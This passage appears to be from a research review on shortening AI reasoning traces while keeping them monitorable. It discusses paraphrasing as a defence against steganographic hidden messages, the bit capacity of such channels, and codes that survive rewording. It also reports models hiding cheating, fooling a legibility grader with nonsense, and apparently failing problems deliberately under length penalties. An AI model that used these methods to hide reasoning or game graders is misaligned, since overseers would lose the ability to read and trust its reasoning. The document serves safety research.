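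Ordinary answers had a measured entropy of about 600 bits per kilobyte, which limits how much hidden information they could carry. Rewording left room for about three bits per kilobyte, or about 0.5% of that, so it removed nearly all the capacity for a hidden message.

Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of honest answers. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compared each answer with a reference, performance fell by 8%. On the maths questions in AQUA-RAT, the loss was very small. The paraphrased answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own attempts, so the paraphraser was not just solving the problems again. But the judge scored only how good the maths reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was right. The small loss is therefore weaker evidence that a model could continue from the paraphrased steps without making more mistakes.

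Leaks can also be uneven, which an average doesn't show. One scheme used 30-bit messages and got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser without looking suspicious. By the capacity formula, it would do this if about 8% of its messages arrived whole, with most answers leaking nothing. A low average therefore doesn't rule out harm if a single complete message is enough to cause it.

### How far 3 bits per kilobyte goes

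At four characters per token, a 4-kilobyte trace has about 1,000 tokens and a 40-kilobyte trace has about 10,000. The table uses the coin puzzle and the game with a ball under one of five cups to show what the hidden bits in each trace could record.

| Trace | Hidden bits at 3 per kilobyte | Coin states | Positions of the ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 kilobytes | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| 40 kilobytes | 120 | 120 | 51 |

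Twelve bits can select one of 4,096 options, and 120 bits can spell out about 25 random letters. Rewarding shorter traces reduces the total number of bits they can hide. Hou and colleagues cut a small model's responses by about two-thirds, which at this rate would have reduced the total from about 124 bits to 43. This estimate assumes that the rate Roger and Greenblatt measured on ordinary answers also applies to shortened text.

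Whether a few bits matter depends on what the receiver already knows. One bit can signal that a conversation looks like a test, or tell another copy of the model to go ahead with a plan they both know. Twelve bits can't describe a new plan in any detail, but they could select a plan from a list both copies share. In Roger and Greenblatt's demonstration with stock opening sentences, about 4 bits were enough to change the model's answers.

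To use hidden bits for reasoning, a model would also have to compute with them. Schulz and colleagues found that models learn to hide a known message far more easily than to reason through hidden text, so a channel that can carry 12 bits doesn't give a model 12 bits of useful working memory. Roger and Greenblatt's limit is therefore a conservative upper bound on the information a model could use for hidden reasoning.

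But their limit applies only to information that passes from one reworded block to the next. If the paraphraser rewords the text after every kilobyte, the model first writes about 250 tokens in its own wording and can use any code within them. Shorter blocks would leave less room for this but interrupt the model more often. Roger warned in the later discussion that repeated rewording could also degrade the text, because each new paragraph would imitate the paraphraser's style and then be paraphrased again.

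Time may be a bigger obstacle than cost for developers who shorten traces to make models faster. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo reword GPT-4's answers would have raised costs by about 5% but response time by 50%, because the smaller model was only twice as fast. Suppose a length reward cuts the time a model spends on a trace from 10 seconds to 5. A paraphraser that writes twice as fast needs 2.5 seconds to produce a version of the same length, which uses up half of the time saved. If it expands the trace to its original length, it needs 5 seconds, which uses up all of it.

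### Choices that rewording keeps

A faithful paraphrase must preserve the text's meaning, so it can leave in place information that a model hides in its choice of content. A writer can illustrate an abstract idea with many different examples, and the choice of example can carry several bits. The paraphraser may recognise this but be too weak to rebuild the explanation around a different example. Roger and Greenblatt give the more extreme case of a large prime number in a cryptographic program. A paraphraser might suspect that the number hides information but be unable to generate another that works.

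In other cases, the paraphraser can't tell which changes are safe. Two function calls in a program may work in either order, or the second may depend on the first, and working out which can take a deep understanding of the code. Swapping the calls may break the program, but leaving them in place preserves any information hidden in their order. Variable names are easier to change because a tool can replace a name everywhere at once, but this isn't safe if outside programs also use the name. In the packing task, GPT-5.5 recorded hidden values in its choice of items, so any accurate rewording would have kept the record.

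Roger and Greenblatt propose penalising text that is hard to reword. An evaluator could mark down an unusual example where a standard one would do, or a prime number that doesn't come from a common library. Coding standards could remove optional choices about order. They didn't test these measures on code or scientific papers, where they thought paraphrasing might be harder.

They did test a simpler evaluator that penalised suspicious-looking answers, and it ruled out the most blatant schemes. The remaining problem is that the paraphraser and the receiver can miss different things. Suppose an answer hides *n* bits, and each of them independently spots the hidden message with probability *q*. The message gets through when the receiver spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is roughly

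*n* · *q* · (1 − *q*)

For a 30-bit message, an average of 7.5 bits per answer gets through when *q* is 50%, 2.7 bits when it is 90%, and 0.3 bits when it is 99%. If the paraphraser and the receiver always missed the same messages, nothing would get through, because the receiver would miss whatever the paraphraser left in place. This is a reason to use a paraphraser similar to the model it checks, but a similar paraphraser is also more likely to interpret the model's codes and preserve them.

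Zhou and May tested how well signals survive rewording when a model carries them in its pattern of reasoning instead of its wording. They hid random messages averaging 4.4 to 6.4 bits in solutions by four open models, then reworded the solutions. The receiver recovered the entire message in 89–99% of the science solutions and 30–86% of the maths solutions. For every model and both sets of questions, it did better with these messages than with messages carried by set phrases.

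They also told the paraphraser which pattern to remove. On science questions, this cut the recovery rate by 58 to 72 percentage points for the three models they tested, to between 20% and 41%. If every message from GPT-OSS-120B had been 4.4 bits long, Roger and Greenblatt's formula would put the capacity at roughly 4.3 bits after ordinary rewording and 0.9 bits when the paraphraser was told the pattern.

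A paraphraser told to preserve meaning can leave most of a short message intact, but these results don't show that paraphrasing is useless against messages hidden in wording. Messages carried by set phrases also survived in 76% to 90% of the science solutions, much more often than Roger and Greenblatt's results would suggest. One likely reason is that the phrases had meanings of their own, which a faithful paraphraser would keep. Zhou and May's main tests also used the same model to write and reword each solution. With a different paraphraser, message recovery on maths rose by 29 points for one model and fell by 38 for another.

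The experiment gave the models a code, so it provides no evidence that a model would develop one. It also didn't measure whether a monitor would notice anything odd. The informed paraphraser was told which pattern carried the message, which a developer usually wouldn't know. The developer would have to guess, or standardize many kinds of reasoning at once and risk losing some that the model needed.

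Paraphrasing also doesn't restore information that a trace omits. Roger and Greenblatt point out that their method removes hidden information without making the text more faithful. If a trace leaves out the colleague's opinion that decided a medical answer, a paraphrase will leave it out too. A commenter on Roger's later experiment described a related case, in which a model gives a readable argument for an answer it already favours for reasons it doesn't state. Paraphrasing would preserve that argument, and the model would reach the same answer.

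### Rewording shorthand

Ordinary prose is fairly easy to reword because it contains more words than its meaning needs. "Flip makes it tails" can become "after the flip, the coin shows tails" without losing meaning. The shorthand version of that step, "F→T", has nothing to spare, so a paraphraser that drops or changes one character may change the step. This makes both uses of paraphrasing less reliable for the traces that a length reward is most likely to produce.

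The table shows what could happen to two short traces for the coin puzzle, one in legible shorthand and the other in a private code of invented words.

| What the paraphraser does | Legible shorthand | Private code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the symbols unchanged | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
| Replaces each symbol with a new one, consistently | Accuracy may hold or fall | Accuracy may hold or fall |
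| Writes the steps out in full | Accuracy probably holds | Not possible unless the paraphraser can read the code |
| Drops or garbles symbols | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a trace contained a code, since the paraphraser may have destroyed steps that anyone could have read. If accuracy holds, a code may have survived the paraphrasing. Only the third row distinguishes a coded trace from a readable one. If a paraphraser that hasn't seen the question can write out every step in full sentences, and the model still reaches the right answer from them, the short trace was legible to at least one other model.

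In his maths experiment, Roger also trained a weaker base model on traces with random words deleted, which shows how much damage alone can lower accuracy. Removing 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and removing 20% lowered it much more. The loss was about the same for original and reworded traces, so he called the result ambiguous evidence about codes and noted that base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text. Deleting a word from a compressed trace should do more harm, because a larger share of its words record a necessary step. A fair test of compressed traces would need to first estimate the loss from damage alone, for example by rewording equally short traces that people had already confirmed were readable.

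The change in style can also affect accuracy. *Shape of Thought* used a language model to reword human-written reasoning in a style closer to the trained model's own, and training on the reworded version improved performance. If paraphrasing moves a trace away from a model's usual style, accuracy may fall even if the trace contained no hidden information. If it moves the trace closer, the resulting gain may mask a drop in accuracy from removing a code.

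Roger discarded the pairs, about 10% of the total, in which the reworded trace was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original. A paraphraser that wrote compressed traces out in full would nearly always fail this filter. Without the filter, the model might use the many extra tokens as filler, which could make up for the loss of a code, and the test would show no drop. Comparing the expanded traces with the original short traces padded with filler to the same length would help separate the two effects.

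### Paraphrasing during training

Paraphrasing could also prevent a code from developing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes a version in which a separate model, which training doesn't update, rewrites the trace during reinforcement learning before the main model continues or answers. If the main model starts to write "vel" for tails and the paraphraser garbles it, the main model loses track of the coin and gets no reward. A notation that the paraphraser can follow leads to more right answers, so training favours it.

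A length reward might encourage a model to move gradually from clipped notes to a private code. Paraphrasing the reasoning during training would address this, because further abbreviation would increase the reward only while another model could still interpret the text. A person might still be unable to follow it, since a language model may be able to interpret shorthand that most people can't.

The roadmap also warns that the main model might learn codes that survive the paraphraser, and some experimental evidence supports this. According to the roadmap, Mathew and colleagues systematically tested many paraphrasers and found that two language models could still pass hidden messages if training pushed them hard enough to get past the paraphraser. The experiment tested steganographic messaging between colluding models, so it shows that training can defeat a paraphraser, but not that a model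 would learn to encode its own reasoning in a way that survives paraphrasing.

This also limits how far Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 3 bits per kilobyte applies. They assume that developers will train the paraphraser after the main model's weights are fixed, and they exclude encoding schemes that exploit weaknesses such training could correct. When reinforcement learning includes a fixed paraphraser, the main model can adapt to it instead, with thousands of attempts to find encodings that survive paraphrasing. The capacity could then be much higher than it was for schemes that people designed by hand.

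The roadmap proposes training with one paraphraser and deploying with another that is as different as possible, in the hope that a code adapted to the first would fail with the second. In Zhou and May's experiment, however, replacing the paraphraser sometimes made hidden messages easier to recover. This is only indirect evidence against the proposal, because those messages didn't come from training against a paraphraser.

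Commenters on Roger's experiment suggested a milder form of training, in which the model would practise solving problems while a paraphraser rewrote its paragraphs along the way. This might remove the accuracy loss caused by unfamiliar interruptions. Roger proposed a variant that uses imitation to teach the model to continue from reworded blocks, but he pointed out that the model might then learn a reworded version of any code already present. Both were proposals for experiments, and his published result covers only imitation of complete reworded traces.

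When paraphrasing is combined with a length reward, the reward can count either the tokens the model writes or the tokens in the paraphrase. If it counts what the model writes, the model can save tokens with any shorthand that the paraphraser understands. The paraphraser may then write the steps out in full, giving the model extra text to compute over that the reward doesn't count. If the reward counts the paraphrase, abbreviations save almost nothing, because the paraphraser expands them again. The model could then shorten the paraphrase only by including less content in its trace, so the reward would encourage it to drop padding but also to leave out steps that a monitor needs.

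## How can traces be shortened without losing readability?

Paraphrasing can't restore a step that a model has left out, so a developer who wants short, readable traces has to keep the model from omitting it. Success depends largely on where the length reward applies. Some rewards discourage long traces on every problem, while others apply only where the model probably doesn't need the extra text.

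### Saving tokens where the model can spare them

The table compares five ways to shorten traces. The last column is an inference from how each reward works, since no experiment has ranked the five methods this way.

| Method | When a shorter trace earns more | Pressure to drop necessary steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard budget or low target | Whenever the response exceeds a set length | High on problems that need more space |
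| Group-relative reward | Whenever another response to the same problem is shorter | Moderate, and it never stops |
| Penalty scaled by accuracy | On every problem, but less on hard ones | Lower on hard problems |
| Penalty on mastered problems only | When every sampled answer is right | None on unsolved problems at first |
| Reward for restating useful facts | Never directly | Low |

A method called ALP, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares with several others, scales the penalty by accuracy:

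*R* = *c* − β · *n* · max(*a*, 1/*G*)

Here *a* is the share of the *G* sampled responses that are correct, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a model solves one problem on all eight attempts and another on only one, the penalty per token is eight times as large for the first problem.

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, removed the penalty entirely from problems the model hadn't mastered. They sampled eight responses to each problem and penalised length only if all eight were right. Even then, a response lost reward only if it was longer than the group's median:

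*R* = *c* − *g* · clip((*n* − median) / (longest − median), 0, 1)

The term *g* is 1 if every response is right and 0 otherwise. In the earlier group of four responses, the 100-token answer was wrong and the answers of 200, 300 and 500 tokens were right. This makes *g* 0, so there is no length penalty and all three right answers earn 1. If the 100-token answer had also been right, the median would be 250 tokens and the rewards would be 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, from shortest to longest. The longest response would lose its whole reward because the model had solved the same problem in fewer tokens.

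In their main experiment, Li and colleagues drew a tenth of each batch from mastered problems and used the rest to train for correctness. They shortened the responses of MiMo-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, by 18.8% with a loss of 0.3 points on competition maths, and by 37.5% with a loss of 2.7 points. Penalties with one threshold for all problems shortened responses more slowly. Cutting responses off at the target length made training unstable and filled many outputs with meaningless repetition.

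The reported reduction of 20% to 40% applies to the compression stage, and much of it disappeared when Li and colleagues went back to training for accuracy alone. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 15 steps of compression shortened responses by 21%, but only a 10% reduction remained after the next accuracy stage. After a second round, the model was over a point more accurate than at the start, and its responses were 3% shorter.

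During training with a length penalty, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote clipped notes such as "cosine even, sine odd", which a reader who knows the subject can follow. It largely went back to ordinary sentences after the penalty was removed. This is good evidence that penalizing length produces readable shorthand, and that the shorthand need not be permanent.

Mastery only measures whether the model still gets the right answer, though, and a monitor may need text that the model doesn't need to reach that answer. On a problem it always solves, a model could stop mentioning a misleading hint without losing any reward. Traces also got shorter on tasks where nobody had checked for mastery. After training only on maths, MiMo-7B-RL wrote 32% less on coding problems and 23% less on instruction-following tests.

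The selective penalty also doesn't stop by itself. The median length is calculated from the model's latest responses, so it falls as they get shorter. When Li and colleagues kept compressing, every model they tried eventually dropped its reasoning rather than encoding it, and gave wrong answers immediately. They think the models learned to fail problems to avoid the length penalty. Under the formula, a wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a right one, so this explanation depends on training comparing responses within a group, where a long right answer can get a below-average reward.

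Two other approaches show how much the training target matters. *ShorterBetter* (2025) aims for the shortest length at which a model reliably gives a good enough answer, which leaves no room for text that only a reader needs. *REFACT* (2026) trains a model to restate the facts it needs from a long document, without a length reward. Its traces still became shorter, and they kept the evidence behind the answer. REFACT seems the safest of these approaches for monitoring, but it suits tasks with source documents better than tasks that need long calculations.

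### Why accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Some shortening can improve a model's accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes training three small models with different length controls and penalty strengths. On many maths and coding tests, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On one competition maths test, Qwen3-4B-Base was right 24.7% of the time with responses of about 6,600 tokens. With no length penalty, its responses were more than 12,000 tokens long and it was right 19.5% of the time.

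Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota traced this to two opposing effects. They sampled many answers to each problem and found the most common one. With longer responses, the most common answer was right on more problems, but a larger share of the individual answers differed from it. Past the peak, the increased disagreement outweighed the improvement. In several settings, answers also differed more when responses were very short, and the most common answer was wrong more often.

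Over-compression therefore probably hinders monitoring both by removing steps from the trace and by making the model's answers less consistent. Inconsistency accounted for much of the lost simulatability in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments. Moderate shortening could make answers more consistent if the original model was past its peak. This is an inference, because nobody has measured monitorability along these curves.

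The trace length that gives the best accuracy differs between models, so a developer has to find it by testing. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version trained without a length penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised ones. The most accurate length also may not be the most monitorable. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitorability generally improves as traces get longer, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing longer contexts during training may hinder monitorability even when it improves performance.

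### Training traces to predict the output

Another option is to repair a trace after compressing it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did this by training for mutual information, which measures how much a trace reduces uncertainty about the model's output. For a prompt *X*, a trace *Z* and an output *O*, it is

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *H*(*O* | *X*) − *H*(*O* | *X*, *Z*)

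where *H* is entropy. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer heads or tails to a coin puzzle, and its trace always settles which. The uncertainty falls from one bit to zero, so the mutual information is one bit. If the model always answers tails, the mutual information is zero whatever the trace contains, because there was no uncertainty to remove.

Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly, because it involves every trace the model might write. Anwar and colleagues estimate it with the comparison that they had used earlier to discourage decorative derivations in maths. In a group of *n* traces for the same prompt, the reward for trace *i* is

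*r*ᵢ = [log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log ((1/*n*) · Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))] / |*o*ᵢ|

where |*o*ᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, so the bracket is log₂(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.6 bits.

The new training stage has no reward for right answers and uses no monitor. To concentrate on the least informative traces, Anwar and colleagues cap each group's rewards at the 75th percentile, so the top quarter gains nothing by becoming more informative still. They also limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given trace:

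maximise the capped mutual-information reward, subject to χ²(*p*_new(*O* | *X*, *Z*), *p*_old(*O* | *X*, *Z*)) ≤ ε

The χ² divergence is the sum of (*p*_new − *p*_old)² / *p*_old over possible outputs, and ε is the amount of change allowed. The mutual-information reward updates only the trace tokens, and the limit updates only the output tokens.

To test the method on shortened traces, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, to write shorter traces on graduate-level science questions, using Li and colleagues' selective penalty. Another model then graded each trace's legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two grades. The table shows results on science questions and competition maths.

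| Version of the model | Science: median tokens | Science: score | Maths: median tokens | Maths: score | Maths: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 881 | 3.79 | 2,646 | 3.87 | 77.9% |
| Compressed for 100 steps | 367 | 3.62 | 1,583 | 3.73 | 60.8% |
| Compressed for 200 steps | 261 | 3.48 | 1,255 | 3.63 | 58.8% |
| 200 steps, then mutual-information training with ε = 1 | 384 | 3.66 | 1,637 | 3.69 | 64.2% |

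On science questions, the extra stage restored 56% of the monitorability that 200 steps of compression had removed, and kept 80% of the token savings. On maths it restored 24% and kept 73%. On a broad test of professional knowledge, it restored 42% and kept 82%.

Stopping the compression earlier would have done nearly as well. After 100 steps, the model scored 3.62 on science, 0.04 below the repaired model at about the same length. That gap is roughly the standard error that Anwar and colleagues report for similar scores. On maths, the 100-step model scored higher than the repaired one with slightly fewer tokens. The repair method looks better when it starts from the 100-step model and uses a smaller ε of 0.5, which raised the science score to 3.72 at 486 tokens. A straight line between the results of the original and 100-step models would give about 3.66 at that length.

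The selective penalty didn't keep this model's traces intact, and the model's maths accuracy fell by 19 points. Monitorability fell mainly because the compressed traces left reasoning out. Coverage fell from 3.67 to 3.24 on science questions, while the combined scores imply that legibility fell only from about 3.9 to 3.7.

Compression also gave the model somewhat more control over its trace. GPT-OSS-120B followed instructions about how to write its trace in 3.2% of cases before compression and 9.1% after 200 steps. Shorter traces may offer fewer chances to break an instruction, but the second figure is still 6.1% after adjusting for length, so length may not explain the whole increase. The extra training stage didn't reverse the increase.

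### Could the trace predict the output in a private code?

High mutual information between a trace and the answer doesn't guarantee that people can read the trace. If a model wrote "mor" before every answer of heads and "vel" before every answer of tails, the trace would carry a full bit about the answer. It would carry just as much information if the model always argued for the opposite of the answer it then gave. In an earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues also worried that a model could maximise mutual information by copying its answer into the trace, though they didn't see this happen.

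The compression experiments guard against a new code by limiting how much the model's outputs can change. Suppose the old model answered "tails" 90% of the time after a certain trace, and training reversed this so that it answered "heads" 90% of the time. The χ² divergence for that trace would be about 7.1, far above the experiments' limits of 0.5 and 1. Raising "tails" from 90% to 95% would add only 0.03. The model can therefore gain mutual information with much less divergence by choosing traces with an established meaning than by giving traces new meanings.

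Anwar and colleagues tested for a private code in the traces of a coding model that had learned to cheat and to hide the cheating. After the extra training, they gave the model's new traces to its old version and had that version write the solutions. The old version solved 47.6% of the problems, and the new version solved 48.2% from the same traces. If the new traces had relied on a private code, the old version should have done noticeably worse.

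This protection doesn't cover the case where compression has already given "vel" a private meaning. The reference model is the one that enters the extra stage, so the limit would help to preserve that meaning. Comparing against the model from before compression would close the gap, although a long trace and a clipped one may lead to different outputs for harmless reasons. The legibility grades show no sign that GPT-OSS-120B had developed private meanings like this.

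### Rewarding legibility directly

A developer could also reward the model for readable text. This could preserve full sentences, defined symbols and a single language, all of which a reward for short traces tends to erode. The readability reward would have to outweigh the penalty for the extra tokens. With a length penalty of 0.002 per token, a bonus of 0.1 for full sentences increases the total reward only if they add fewer than 50 tokens.

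However, GPT-OSS-120B lost more coverage than legibility. Rewarding coverage would address the missing steps, but a model could still earn the reward with a complete argument unrelated to its answer.

Models also learn to write what a particular grader rewards. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* rewarded illegible text, and the model fooled a weak grader by writing nonsense before its ordinary working. A model rewarded for legibility could similarly write a tidy explanation to satisfy the grader and do its real reasoning elsewhere. Unlike a length reward, a legibility reward pushes the model to make its text look normal, so it could encourage the model to disguise its reasoning, although steganographic reasoning seems hard to learn.

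Rewarding a trace for being useful is less prone to this problem than rewarding its appearance. Paraphrasing traces during training rewards usefulness indirectly, because the main model benefits only from notation the paraphraser can follow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes adding one reward for traces that affect the answer and another for traces that are sufficient to reach it. Both rewards made concrete steps and explicit calculations more common and the vocabulary less varied. That seems a good tradeoff for monitoring, though neither reward requires the steps to be in a language people know.

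### Leaving the content alone

Baker and colleagues argue against putting strong pressure on traces. Because it is hard to tell when a model has started to obscure its reasoning, they suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" in the form of traces that are longer or less tidy than they would like. Keeping the monitor out of training also keeps it useful as a test, since the model has not been trained to satisfy it.

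A length reward already optimises the trace by scoring its tokens directly, so a developer who uses one can't claim to have left the trace alone. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that even a reward for the final answer alone can reshape a trace.

Both sides are partly right, because penalizing a trace's content and rewarding its brevity teach a model different things. A content penalty encourages the model to hide a particular subject, while a length reward encourages it to leave out whatever the answer doesn't need. That may include evidence of misbehaviour, but the length reward doesn't single it out. A developer can reasonably reward short traces while refusing to penalize their content. Mutual-information training falls between the two, since it changes the trace directly but never shows the model what a monitor flags.

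### Checks during compression

The table lists checks that a developer could run while shortening traces, and marks how well established each one is.

| Check | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Measure monitorability before release | Established at OpenAI |
| Measure it at several levels of compression | Established in research; routine use by developers is a recommendation inferred from the evidence |
| Train a control without the length reward | Established in research; same recommendation |
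| Change or remove odd text and see whether answers change | Established in research, but the results are hard to interpret |
| Give shortened traces to the original model | Inferred from Anwar and colleagues' test |
| Compare the model's own predictions with an outside monitor's | Inferred from theory |

OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research and tested GPT-6 Astra's monitorability before release. A single measurement at the end of training can't show when monitorability fell or how many tokens the developer saved in exchange. Measuring at several points would have shown that GPT-OSS-120B's science score fell by 0.18 while its traces shrank by 514 tokens, then by another 0.14 while they shrank by only 106 more. Li and colleagues stop compressing when accuracy starts a sustained decline. A developer could apply the same rule to monitorability too, and stop when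 either measure starts such a decline.

The grader used for these measurements should not be part of the reward. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the language model Grok 4 Fast rated the legibility of traces that other models had written under token budgets. Such graders can detect unreadable text, but hint tests are better at finding influences that a trace leaves out.

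A control run should use the same starting model, problems, number of training steps and rewards for correctness, but no length reward. Otherwise a developer could blame compression for changes that reinforcement learning would have caused anyway. Comparing the two trained models also shows changes in behavior outside the trace. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, by the two researchers who ran the spelling test, reports that a length penalty made Qwen3-4B take more shortcuts and refuse more often on tasks involving fraud or deception. The researchers found no critically bad side effects overall.

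If odd text appears in a trace, the first thing to check is whether the model's answer depends on it. Deleting the text, as Jose did in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, can lower accuracy simply because the remaining trace is unfamiliar to the model. Anwar and colleagues used a test that leaves the trace intact. They sampled 32 continuations from a series of points in each trace and checked whether the text between two points changed the probability of the trace's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In GPT-OSS-120B, the share of traces with at least one such stretch of text fell from 41.9% to 37.4% after compression and returned to 41.9% after mutual-information training with ε = 1. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these changes could be noise. The test can also miss text that affects the answer only in combination with later text.

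The last two checks in the table could help to separate a code from an omission. The original model should be able to continue from a shortened trace written in ordinary shorthand, but not from one that depends on meanings the compressed model learned during compression. A missing step should make the output harder to predict for every reader, including another copy of the compressed model, while a private code should make it harder mainly for other readers. A developer would also need to measure how much better a copy of the model predicts the output than other readers do before compression, because a model can always draw on its own knowledge of the problem as well as the words in its trace.
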